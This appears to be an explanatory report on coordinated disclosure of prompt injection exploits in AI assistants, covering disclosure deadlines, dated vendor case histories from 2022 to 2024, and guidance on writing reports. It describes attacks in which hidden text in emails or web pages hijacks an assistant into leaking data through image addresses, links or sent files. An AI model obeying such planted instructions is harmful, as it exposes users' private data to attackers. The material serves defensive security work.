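# Disclosing prompt injection exploits in AI assistants: timelines, researchers and vendors

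## What coordinated disclosure is and what an injection exploit is

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. It is a security problem for AI assistants, which use large language models to read email, browse the web, open files or write code for people. Someone who finds a working injection against an assistant has information that the vendor needs to fix the product and that a criminal could use as is. The customary way to handle this information is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and agrees with the vendor on when to publish it.

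Coordinated disclosure is much older than AI assistants. According to the *CERT Guide to CVD*, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports between researchers and vendors since 1988. The vocabulary and deadlines of coordinated disclosure developed around programs that people install on their own machines. Researchers adopted both when they began reporting injection exploits in 2022, but the fit is imperfect.

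### Indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious text into the assistant. In an indirect one, the attacker plants the text in content the assistant will read later, such as a web page, an email or a code repository.

Suppose an accountant has an AI assistant that can read her inbox, open files on the company drive and send mail. A stranger emails her an ordinary enquiry. Below it, in white text on a white background, is a paragraph telling any AI system that reads the message to find the latest payroll file and send it to an outside address. When the accountant asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the message, treats the hidden paragraph as an instruction and sends the file. She has not clicked on anything, and the attacker has not logged in to any of her accounts. Security researchers call this data exfiltration, which here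 means sending private data the assistant can access to an attacker. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a similar case involving inbox messages instead of a file.

The theft requires three things together, which practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them stops this attack but also removes much of what makes the assistant useful. A coding agent, an AI assistant that reads and writes code and can run commands, adds another danger because an attacker who hijacks it may be able to run commands on a programmer's machine.

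The weakness comes from how language models take in text. The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence. Labels mark off the parts, and some developers train their models to rank instructions by source, but this ranking is a learned tendency that a cleverly worded email can sometimes overcome. The model can't ignore the email either, because it has to read it to summarise it. Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data separately so that the database never runs the data, but there is no such separation inside a language model.

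Engineers can enforce security rules in ordinary software outside the model. One design, CaMeL, does this by turning the user's request into restricted code and tracking where each piece of data came from. The Frontier Model Forum says CaMeL provides deterministic guarantees, which detection by another AI system cannot. The Forum also warns that strict controls of this general kind can reduce usefulness, so vendors commonly combine them with filters that catch only some attacks.

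### The stages of a report

An injection exploit is a specific text in a specific place that gets a specific product to do something harmful. It normally goes from discovery to publication as follows.

| Stage | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone finds the flaw and works out how to reproduce it | Finder |
| Report | A description and evidence go to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC | Reporter, usually the finder |
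| Receipt | The vendor confirms that the report has arrived, without yet accepting the finding | Vendor or coordinator |
| Triage | The vendor makes a first judgement of whether the report is valid, in scope and urgent | Vendor, sometimes with a coordinator |
| Fix | The vendor changes the product, and the reporter checks the change | Vendor and reporter |
| Publication | One or more of the parties describe the flaw in public | Reporter, vendor or coordinator |

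CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists slightly different stages. It has no separate stage for receipt, and it ends with deployment, when whoever runs the software, whom CERT/CC calls the deployer, installs the fix. For a program on ten thousand office computers, deployment can be the slowest stage.

The embargo is the period between the private report and publication. Time to fix is the number of days from the first private report to a working fix. The two periods can end at different times, because a researcher may publish before any fix exists or wait weeks after a fix to publish.

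A bug bounty is a programme that pays for accepted reports, usually under conditions. Safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action over research that follows its rules. A CVE is a public identifier for one software vulnerability, which lets people confirm they are discussing the same one. A silent fix is made without a public notice that the flaw existed. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The guide advises vendors to offer safe harbour, avoid silent fixes and respond to researchers within a stated time, such as two to three business days. It also recommends keeping reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them.

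### Private, coordinated and full disclosure

Under private disclosure, the vendor decides what happens after the report, including whether the public ever learns of the flaw. The case for it is that few people can attack a flaw that few people know about, and that the vendor gets time to test a fix properly. But secrecy also removes much of the vendor's reason to hurry. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) criticized vendors for using the word "responsible" to delay fixes indefinitely, sometimes for years, while attackers rediscovered the same flaws.

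Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw without the vendor's agreement, whether or not it is fixed. Its defenders argue that attackers may already be using the flaw, that a warning lets users protect themselves at once, and that publicity makes vendors act. A reader who commented under Google's post objected that only a knowledgeable administrator who is free to change settings without testing them first can act on such a warning. Most home users never see it. Users of an AI assistant may find it somewhat easier to protect themselves, since disconnecting the assistant from a mailbox takes little skill, but they still have to hear about the flaw.

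In coordinated disclosure, the researcher seeks the vendor's cooperation without giving the vendor a veto, and most organisations that practise it set a deadline. If the deadline passes and the researcher publishes over the vendor's objection, a coordinated process has ended in full disclosure. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" differently, for an arrangement in which the vendor always sets the date. That is closer to what this report calls private disclosure. Its researchers had worked that way for over a decade, and they report that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. This is one group's experience, with no comparison group, but it led to the best-known deadline in the field.

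Project Zero thinks that publishing an unfixed flaw when its disclosure deadline expires has a roughly neutral short-term effect on users' safety. Its reports typically reveal one part of an exploit chain, and anyone able to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. This argument applies poorly to prompt injection, where the published text may be the entire attack and a reader can copy it. Project Zero concedes something close to this when it observes that opportunistic attackers wait for design flaws and logic bugs that need little further work.

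### Where 45, 90 and 120 days came from

The 45-day convention is the oldest of the three. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced on the Bugtraq security mailing list that from 9 October 2000 CERT/CC would publish every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch was available. The general rule still stands in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, although CERT/CC now says it may decline to publish some reports. It considers 45 days tough enough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter limit would help. It publishes sooner if there is evidence of exploitation, and allows longer if the repair means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. The starting point is slightly ambiguous, because CERT/CC tells vendors that the 45 days run from its first attempt to contact them.

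In 2010, Google proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing critical flaws in widely deployed software. Project Zero then adopted a 90-day limit, and in February 2015 Google (2015) extended it to the rest of the company, calling it "middle-of-the-road" compared with CERT/CC's 45 days, Yahoo's 90 and the Zero Day Initiative's 120. Google offered some evidence that vendors could meet the limit. They had fixed 154 Project Zero bugs by then, 85% of them within 90 days. That percentage makes the policy look slightly more successful than it was, because it excludes bugs that were still open. In a fuller count from July 2025, Project Zero had 2,131 reports under the 90-day rule and had published 95 of them without a patch.

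Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero will cut those 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets 30 or 45 days for flaws that the company reports to others from January 2027.

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), now part of the security firm TrendAI, buys vulnerabilities from independent researchers and reports them to vendors. According to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*, ZDI introduced a six-month patching deadline while it belonged to HP, when about 120 of its reports were awaiting a fix and some were three years old. It later shortened the deadline to 120 days. In *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, Gorenc (2022) wrote that ZDI's records of reports and patches justified this change,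 which had helped vendors fix vulnerabilities faster. Gorenc gave no figures, and ZDI has a commercial interest because it sells protection to customers while vendors work on their patches.

The three deadlines are only partly comparable. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* gives 120 days to a vendor that has responded, and if the deadline expires, the Initiative publishes a limited advisory with advice on protection. Project Zero counts from the report and makes its technical description public. All three bodies based their deadlines on a judgement of how fast vendors could reasonably produce a patch, not on a measurement of when secrecy stops protecting users.

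### How AI assistants differ from conventional software

For an installed program, an embargo covers the time the vendor takes to write the patch and the time users take to install it. Willis (2021) announced that Project Zero would allow for the second period by withholding technical details for 30 days after a patch that met the deadline. Silvanovich calls the time between a fix's release and its installation the "patch gap". Many AI assistants run on the vendor's servers, where a single change reaches every user. This closes the patch gap and removes most of the reason for secrecy after the fix. Attackers also have no downloaded patch to analyze for clues.

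When a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, the researcher cannot inspect the change. Silvanovich notes that agreeing on whether a bug is fixed has been a particular problem with code that vendors do not ship to users. Server-side repair also makes silent fixes easier. Users have nothing to install, so the standard objection to silent fixes, that customers are slow to install an update when nobody has told them what it repairs, does not apply. Users still have an interest in learning that their data was exposed. Coding agents are a partial exception, since many run on the programmer's own computer and still need an update there.

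An injection exploit may also work only some of the time. The Frontier Model Forum describes the failures of models, and of the software that connects them to tools, as probabilistic and hard to predict. Suppose an exploit succeeds on one attempt in ten, and each attempt is independent. A vendor who tries it ten times has about a 35% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.9 to the tenth power), and may reject a valid report. An attacker who sends the same email to a thousand people can expect around a hundred successes. The researcher has the same problem as the vendor when checking a supposed fix, because ten failures in a row are weak evidence that anything has changed. Repeated testing takes time, which is a reason for a longer embargo. But if nobody can say exactly when the flaw is gone, an embargo that lasts "until it is fixed" has no definite end, which makes a fixed date more attractive.

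Some fixes block an exploit without removing its cause. For example, some developers prevent their assistants from automatically opening web addresses that are not already publicly indexed, which stops an attacker from sending data out inside a made-up address. The hidden instructions can still take control of the assistant, and the attacker can look for another way to extract data. Conventional disclosure policies differ on how much time to allow in comparable cases. Google accepted in 2010 that a design error needs more time than a simple memory bug, and CERT/CC extends its deadline for deep changes, but ZDI gives vendors only 30 to 90 days, depending on severity, when an earlier patch was incomplete. ZDI's approach seems the better guide for prompt injection once the vendor has closed the reported route. Waiting for a fix to the underlying weakness could delay publication indefinitely,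 and in the meantime users would lack a good reason to restrict what their assistants can access. However, publication may help attackers find another route.

One technique can also work against many vendors at once, because their assistants share the same weakness. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, call such problems universal flaws and point out that the finder must report to every affected developer separately, since developers do not by default share reports with one another. These flaws make the strongest case for an embargo, but they also make it hardest to keep. If one vendor fixes its product in a week and publishes, it may give attackers a working attack to try on the others. If everyone waits for the slowest vendor, many people have to keep the secret for a long time, and CISA and its partners warn that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. This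 problem also arises outside AI. Project Zero let the embargo on Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that affected much of the computer industry, run to 216 days.

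## The first reports of injection exploits, 2022 to 2024

Shortly before prompt injection had a name, Nicholas Boucher and colleagues at the University of Cambridge found that characters a reader cannot see, or cannot tell from ordinary letters, change how language systems process text. These characters could get a hateful comment past a filter or cause a translation error, even though the text looked normal to a human. This was not prompt injection, since the characters garbled the input and gave no instructions. But like the people who later reported injections, the researchers had to report a weakness in how models read text that affected many vendors.

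### Hidden characters and the vendors who did not respond

According to *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024), the researchers then wrote to people they knew at the affected companies and suggested defences, such as cleaning the input before the model reads it. They assumed that bug bounties would not cover flaws in machine learning, so they did not try them. More than two years later, virtually nothing had changed, except that Google Translate had apparently gained protection against two of the tricks, though it remained vulnerable to a third.

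In June 2021 the same group worked out an attack they called Trojan Source, which uses hidden characters in source code to make a program look harmless to a human reviewer but do something else when it runs. This time they sent formal reports to 13 organisations, starting on 25 July, negotiated a publication date, brought in CERT/CC and went public on 1 November, 99 days after the first report. GitHub and two other code repositories changed how they display such code, four code editors made similar changes, and the team behind the programming language Rust released a fix alongside the publication. Five organisations paid bounties totalling $11,232. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug".

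The deadline and formal process may have helped, but the two cases differed in too many other ways to conclude that they made the difference. A compiler team can add a warning in an afternoon, whereas a vendor may have to retrain a large model, which takes time and money. Boucher also points out that the press covered Trojan Source much more heavily, and that people who build operating systems expect to ship urgent patches while most data scientists do not. Inside a company, the security team and the machine-learning team could each regard the flaw as the other's job. This last explanation seems the most relevant to prompt injection, which also doesn't clearly belong to either team.

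*Talking Trojan* (2022), a summary on the Cambridge group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, ended with a request for other researchers to publish how their own disclosures went. Security papers typically describe a flaw but include little about who answered, when, and with what result. The people who reported injection exploits over the next two years did publish this information, though there is no sign that they were responding to the request.

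### Preamble, OpenAI and a secret that others rediscovered

On 3 May 2022 Preamble, an AI safety startup, told OpenAI that its GPT-3 language model was vulnerable to prompt injection. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble sent more examples the next day. An earlier version of Preamble's page adds that on 19 May the company sent ideas for reducing the risk. The timeline then skips to September. It lists no triage decision, agreed publication date or fix, and the only response it includes from OpenAI is the confirmation of receipt.

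The events of September 2022 came quickly:

- On 5 September, Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, made Preamble's research public as a preprint.
- On 11 September, Riley Goodside, a data researcher, posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3 abandoned a translation task because the text to be translated told it to.
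- On 12 September, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security exploit and proposed the name "prompt injection".
- On 15 September, Twitter users hijacked a GPT-3 bot that promoted remote work. Hundreds of people joined in, and the bot shut down, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database.
- On 22 September, Preamble published the history of its private report, 142 days after sending it.

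In a comment on Schneier (2022), *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems*, Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble said the reason was that the attack was widely reported in the news and people were already using it.

Preamble made the attack public in the preprint six days before Goodside's post, though to a much smaller audience. But Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group, says that the flaw stayed under responsible disclosure until Goodside released it. Preamble waited until 22 September to describe its dealings with OpenAI.

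The case counts against long embargoes on this kind of flaw. The attack took a single English sentence, and anyone playing with GPT-3 could stumble on it. OpenAI also had no obvious fix to finish during the embargo. Willison at first hoped for a way to pass instructions and data to the model separately, as databases do, but by April 2023 he thought this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing models. While the flaw was kept quiet, developers went on building products on GPT-3 without a warning. But Preamble's silence probably did little harm, because few of those products could reach private data in mid-2022, and the company could not have known how soon others would find the flaw.

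### Bing Chat, ChatGPT and the leak through images

By the spring of 2023, assistants could read web pages, and attackers could use injections to steal data. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher who blogs at Embrace The Red, found a leak that appeared in one product after another. Many chat assistants could display images from the web. An attacker's hidden text could make the assistant display an image whose web address contained the user's private data. The user's browser would then send that data to the attacker's server when it fetched the image, without the user clicking on anything.

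This flaw was easier to report than Preamble's because a vendor could stop the browser from fetching the image, and a researcher could then check whether the old attack still worked.

Rehberger reported the leak in Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, on 8 April 2023. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* says that Microsoft acknowledged the problem, began work, and told him on 15 June that it had fixed it. He reran his attacks and they failed. As far as he could tell from outside, Bing Chat now loaded images only from a short list of Microsoft addresses, though he said Microsoft might have made other changes too. He published that month, after the fix, completing an exchange that would be normal for an ordinary web flaw.

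OpenAI, by contrast, marked the same leak in ChatGPT "won't fix" after Rehberger reported it on 9 April 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. The post does not give OpenAI's reasons, so it is hard to judge whether the company thought the risk small, the fix costly, or the behaviour acceptable. The leak would not have stayed secret for long anyway. By 14 April, five days after Rehberger's report, Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, was already discussing a public description of it by another researcher, Roman Samoilenko.

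After the refusal, Rehberger kept building public demonstrations and used his Bing Chat post to urge OpenAI to follow Microsoft. Meanwhile, OpenAI added plugins, web browsing and custom versions called GPTs to ChatGPT, each of which gave attackers more ways to inject instructions or more data to steal. OpenAI introduced its first mitigation in December 2023, more than eight months after the report. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes it as a check in which ChatGPT's web page contacted OpenAI's server before showing an image. Rehberger had demonstrated the full attack the day before.

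The check was only a partial fix. When Rehberger tried to leak single characters, one image at a time, nine of the 36 letters and digits still got through. The iPhone app did not have the check. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, welcomed the change but found it "a bit weird", since OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside addresses. December 2023 is therefore the date of a first mitigation, and using it to calculate ChatGPT's time to fix would make OpenAI look faster than it was.

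The flaw had been public for nearly all of that time, so publicity didn't produce a quick repair. It is harder to say whether it produced the eventual one. Rehberger believed that OpenAI had begun to take the problem seriously, but the growing risk from ChatGPT's new features could also explain the change.

### The same leak at other vendors

Rehberger later reported the leak to Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, *Google Colab AI* (2024) and *GitHub Copilot Chat* give dates. Every date in the table comes from Rehberger alone, except the one for ChatGPT, which Willison's note of 21 December 2023 also supports.

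| Product | Reported | Vendor's answer | Change in place | What changed for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | Acknowledged | 15 June 2023 | Images load only from a few Microsoft addresses |
| ChatGPT | 9 April 2023 | "Won't fix" | December 2023, web version only | A server check blocks many outside images |
| Claude | 12 July 2023 | Validated on 18 July | 26 July 2023 | Images appear only after a click |
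| Google Colab | 29 November 2023 | Confirmed, without a reward | Ticket closed in January 2024 | Images no longer leak data automatically |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 25 February 2024 | Valid and already known, 6 March | 12 June 2024 | Copilot Chat stops showing such images |

One person reported these nearly identical flaws, yet the vendors' answers ranged from a repair in two weeks to a refusal. The quality of the reports can't fully explain this range. Neither can differences between companies, because Rehberger observed that Google itself had triaged, fixed and rewarded similar findings differently. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* says that Google classed the leak in Vertex AI, its service for developers, as an abuse-related method with high impact and low likelihood. Rehberger thought this made sense, because a victim would have had to paste the attacker's text into the prompt.

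The Colab report raised a question that seldom comes up in conventional disclosure, which is whether to report a flaw before it becomes serious. Colab is a tool for writing and running code in shared documents called notebooks. When Rehberger found the leak, Colab's assistant did not yet read the notebooks, so an attacker had to persuade someone to paste in malicious text. If he had waited for Google to add that feature, the same finding would have been serious and might have earned a bounty. He reported it at once, predicted the feature in his report, and got no reward. Google fixed the leak and later added the feature. Rehberger still thought he had done the right thing, and for users he clearly had. But bounties based on a flaw's current severity give other researchers a reason to delay their reports.

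Descriptions of GitHub's fix differ. Rehberger wrote that Copilot Chat no longer seemed to display images of this kind at all. Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, described the fix as a block on images from untrusted domains. Either fix would stop the attack that Rehberger reported, but with the second, an attacker could still try to exploit a trusted domain.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack AI

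Two disclosures in August 2024 concerned assistants that companies had connected to their internal messages and files. Both attacks sent the data out through a link that the user had to click.

The first case again involved hidden characters, this time to carry data out. Rehberger showed that a malicious email could take over Microsoft 365 Copilot, make it look up other messages, and have it write their contents into a link in characters that the screen does not display. The user would see an ordinary link, and clicking it would send the data to the attacker. By his account, he reported the technique to Microsoft in January 2024 and demonstrated complete attacks in January and February. He published on 26 August, once the attacks had stopped working, though he could not tell exactly how Microsoft had fixed the problem. He had waited about seven months, far longer than the 90 days that Project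 Zero allowed, while Microsoft was evidently working on a fix.

On 14 August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor reported to Slack that someone with an account in a company's Slack workspace could make Slack's AI assistant leak information from a colleague's private channel by posting instructions in a public channel. According to PromptArmor's timeline, Slack asked for more information over the next two days. On 19 August, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, and that members of a workspace are meant to be able to search its public channels. PromptArmor published the next day, six days after its report to Slack.

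PromptArmor's complaint was that a public message could steer Slack's assistant into revealing a private one. By PromptArmor's account, Slack's reply did not address this, and said only that public messages were searchable, which nobody disputed. After publication, Slack said that it had investigated and deployed a patch, that the attack worked only in very limited circumstances, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. PromptArmor sells security services for AI products and gained attention from the affair, which is a reason to treat its account of the severity with some caution, although Slack did patch something that it had described as intended behaviour days earlier.

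Six days was too short by CERT/CC's 45-day standard, but such deadlines give a vendor time to produce a repair, and Slack had just indicated that it saw nothing to repair. PromptArmor could have appealed, perhaps by asking for a more senior reviewer. The Cambridge researchers had found in 2021 that asking the vendor's own staff for a review usually reversed a bounty platform's dismissal of a report. An appeal of a week or two would have put users at little extra risk if nobody else knew of the flaw. But until customers heard of the flaw, they had no reason to restrict what the assistant could read.

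### What was customary by the end of 2024

By then, people who published injection exploits usually reported them privately first. They also included a dated timeline in the post, showing how long the vendor had taken by the researcher's account. If the vendor said the behaviour was not a flaw, they treated that as permission to publish, since the vendor then had a weak claim that describing it was irresponsible.

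It is less certain how firmly established these habits were, because so many of the known cases come from Rehberger, who later published a series of such reports in August 2025. Researchers who reported privately, got a refusal and dropped the matter left no timeline to count.

There was no agreement on how much to publish. Rehberger's Bing Chat post included the full text of the attack, which no longer worked on Bing Chat, but ChatGPT had the same leak for another six months. Samoilenko's description was already public, so Rehberger's post probably did little extra harm.

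Vendors also had not agreed on whether an injection was a security flaw, and most had not put a position in writing. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and traced when they changed. Three vendors made changes concerning AI in 2021 and 2022 combined, seven did in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024, thirteen of which explicitly added AI flaws to what they accept. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that some vendors may have accepted such reports earlier under general wording. Still, for most of this period a researcher with an injection exploit had to report it without knowing whether the vendor would regard it as a flaw.

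## Reporting an exploit: channels, contents and vendors' promises

A researcher with a prompt injection exploit first has to find out where the vendor takes reports. Researchers usually start with security.txt, a file that companies can keep in a standard place on their websites. It gives a security contact and often links to a disclosure policy. If there is no such file, the vendor may run a programme on a bug bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, or publish a policy on its own security page.

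### Finding the channel

Piao and colleagues looked for security reporting channels at 264 AI vendors. They drew the vendors from nine AI product categories listed by Gartner, a market research firm, including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms, and counted each company once. For 96 of the vendors (36%), they found no channel, not even an email address for security reports. They may have missed a few channels, but a researcher in a hurry would probably miss them too.

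About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, and another 16% accepted reports without paying for them. Twenty-one more gave only an address or a similar contact. Ten of the bounty programmes were private, so only invited researchers could see their scope. Most vendors without a reporting channel did not make well-known assistants; 68% of data science platforms had no channel, compared with 8% of model providers.

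Large vendors can have too many reporting channels. According to Longpre and colleagues, developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. OpenAI had one form for content that breaks its rules and another, on Bugcrowd, for security flaws. Google sorted prompt attacks into four categories and accepted reports of three of them under its vulnerability programme. An exploit that reads private data or takes an action belongs in the security channel, because staff who review offensive output may not recognise it.

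Many assistants run on another company's model. The coding agent Cursor, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude. Researchers should normally report an exploit to the product's vendor first, since the vendor controls what the assistant can read and do, and can often block the attack without changing the model. They should also tell the model's developer if the same text hijacks other products built on that model. Piao and colleagues recommend that product vendors either forward such reports or state which models they use, so that researchers can report to the developer directly.

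### Reading the scope

The next step is to check whether the vendor accepts reports of this kind of flaw. Piao and colleagues collected 168 policies and contact pages and sorted their contents into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. Only 48 vendors, 18% of the full sample, mentioned AI flaws. The team divided the AI passages in those 48 policies into 422 units. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 units and agreed well (a kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and one then coded the rest.

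They counted how often vendors placed each type of flaw in or out of scope. These are some of the counts:

| Type of flaw named in the policy | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
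| Hallucination (false output presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection is based on only 14 mentions. If three of the accepting vendors had decided otherwise, it would be 50%. The rate also covers only vendors that wrote about the subject. At most ten of the 264 vendors had said in writing that they accept prompt injection reports.

Most of the other vendors, 115 by Piao and colleagues' count, had policies that didn't mention AI. Cursor was among them, yet it has patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. Forty-nine of the 115 used bounty platforms that let a reporter label a submission as an AI flaw, although the label doesn't commit the vendor to accepting it. Only seven vendors in the sample expressly refused AI reports. A policy that doesn't mention AI is therefore a poor reason not to report.

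Four vendors in the table excluded prompt injection, but none excluded unauthorised access to data. "An outside sender can obtain a user's payroll file" is therefore a safer report title than "Prompt injection in the mail assistant", although the person doing triage may still judge the report by its contents.

When vendors explained their exclusions, eight cited a lack of demonstrated impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five said such flaws could not be reproduced reliably. Four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Researchers can supply evidence of impact and reproducibility, but they can't do much about a vendor that regards injection as expected behaviour.

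Policies also change quickly. More than fifteen vendors revised their AI terms in the first eight months of 2025, when the study's data end, so a researcher should read the current version and save a copy. The study's dates for older changes may be unreliable. It dates a note on prompt injection from the software company Asana to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another, but Willison didn't propose the name "prompt injection" until September 2022. This is probably a dating error, and it doesn't affect the counts above.

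### Writing the report

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, asks on its *Security* page (2025) for the usual contents of a vulnerability report: a description, steps to reproduce the flaw, its impact and supporting evidence. A prompt injection report needs more, because the vendor may change the assistant on its servers without notice and the exploit may work only some of the time.

The developers Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted to know which model and version the researcher had used, how they had accessed it and from where. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the forms Longpre and colleagues examined asked only for the model's name, so the researcher has to add the other details unprompted.

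Take the accountant's mail assistant described earlier, and suppose that a researcher has reproduced the theft of the payroll file in a test account. The report might contain the following:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Result | An outside sender can obtain a file from the user's company drive |
| Product | Mail assistant, web version, business account, with the model and version shown in its settings |
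| Date, time and place | 3 November 2026, 09:10 to 11:40 UTC, from Ireland |
| Settings | Mailbox and drive connected, all other settings at their defaults |
| Planted text | In the body of one email, full copy attached |
| User's action | Asked for a summary of the morning's mail, in a new session each time |
| Trials | 20 run, 14 successes, none left out |
| Data or action reached | A dummy payroll file, sent to a server the researcher controls |
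| Logs | Session identifiers, the server's record of each arrival, recordings of one success and one failure |
| Disclosure | Nobody else told so far, with a proposed publication date |

The dummy file proves that an attacker could reach real payroll data, and it does so without exposing anyone's salary. The vendor can use the session identifiers to find the same conversations in its own logs, and those logs may show why some attempts failed. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients also needed to know whether the flaw was already public or soon would be, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms included that question.

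The researcher should define success before starting. Here, an attempt succeeds if the file reaches the outside server. If the assistant follows the hidden instruction but a filter stops the transfer, the attempt counts as a failure, but the report should still list it separately because the attacker did take control of the assistant.

Fourteen successes in 20 trials is a rate of 70%, but another 20 trials would probably give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range for the underlying rate:

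(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.7), n is the number of trials (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is (0.796 ± 0.223) ÷ 1.192, or about 48% to 85%. The report can then state that 14 of 20 trials succeeded (70%, 95% interval 48% to 85%).

This range helps both parties interpret later tests. Suppose the vendor tries the exploit ten times and it never works. Even at a true success rate of 48%, ten straight failures would occur by chance only about once in 700 tests. The vendor should therefore suspect that its version or settings differ from the researcher's before it rejects the report.

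The researcher can use the same reasoning to check a fix. If the exploit now fails 20 times out of 20, something has almost certainly changed, but the attack could still work up to about 14% of the time (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 straight failures. Few researchers will run that many tests by hand, but a script can if the vendor's rules allow automated testing.

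These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the product does not change during testing. If the vendor updated the assistant halfway through the morning, all 14 successes might have come before the update. Listing the trials in order, with times, would show this.

Piao and colleagues found three vendors that also asked researchers to suggest a remedy and two that addressed researchers' own use of AI, for instance by requiring them to disclose it. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports differing only slightly in wording could flood a reporting system, so variants of one exploit should go in a single report.

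### Receipt and promised response times

The researcher should keep an exact copy of the report, the time it was sent, any ticket number and the vendor's first reply, noting whether that reply was automatic or came from a person. Some web forms don't send a copy, so it is worth taking a screenshot before submitting. Without this record, it is hard to respond if the vendor says the report arrived later than it did.

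Vendors that mention AI in their policies promise more to people who submit reports. Piao and colleagues found response commitments in 65% of these policies and 31% of the others, and safe harbour commitments in 67% and 18% respectively. Some vendors gave a fixed period, such as 90 days, while others promised only to reply as soon as possible.

The 48 policies that mention AI came disproportionately from model providers, whose policies were the most complete in general, so the gap between them and the other 120 does not show that writing about AI makes a vendor more generous. Those 120 probably include most or all of the 21 bare contact addresses, which would seldom contain a safe harbour clause. But removing all 21 would raise the share offering safe harbour only from 18% to about 22%, so they explain little of the gap. By these percentages, about one in four of all 264 vendors made a response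 commitment and one in five offered safe harbour.

Written policies also don't show whether vendors keep their promises. Cognition promises to confirm receipt within 48 hours and to resolve valid reports "as quickly as possible". It gives no deadline for triage or for a fix, and it asks researchers not to publish until it has resolved the flaw. Cognition could therefore confirm receipt on time and still expect the researcher to stay silent indefinitely. Rehberger's reports on Devin, part of his August 2025 series, tested these terms.

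A vendor may acknowledge a report quickly without reaching a decision on it, as happened with Preamble's report to OpenAI. A researcher comparing vendors would learn more from dated accounts of past reports than from the vendors' policies, though most of these accounts come from the researchers' side.

### Safe harbour and bounty terms

A vendor's safe harbour promise covers only what the vendor itself will do. In the payroll example, the email might pass through one company's servers, the assistant might belong to a second and the model to a third. A promise from the assistant's vendor would not stop the other two from objecting, and it could not bind a prosecutor.

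The promise also usually depends on following the vendor's rules, which may be vague. One policy in the study prohibited any action that "could potentially harm our LLM systems", which a strict reader could apply to almost any injection test. Three quarters of the policies that required legal compliance but didn't mention AI named no particular law. If the rules don't make clear whether a test is allowed, the researcher should ask the vendor in writing first. Using only test accounts and dummy data lowers the risk whether or not there is a safe harbour clause. Cognition offers no such clause on its page but asks researchers not to access others' data.

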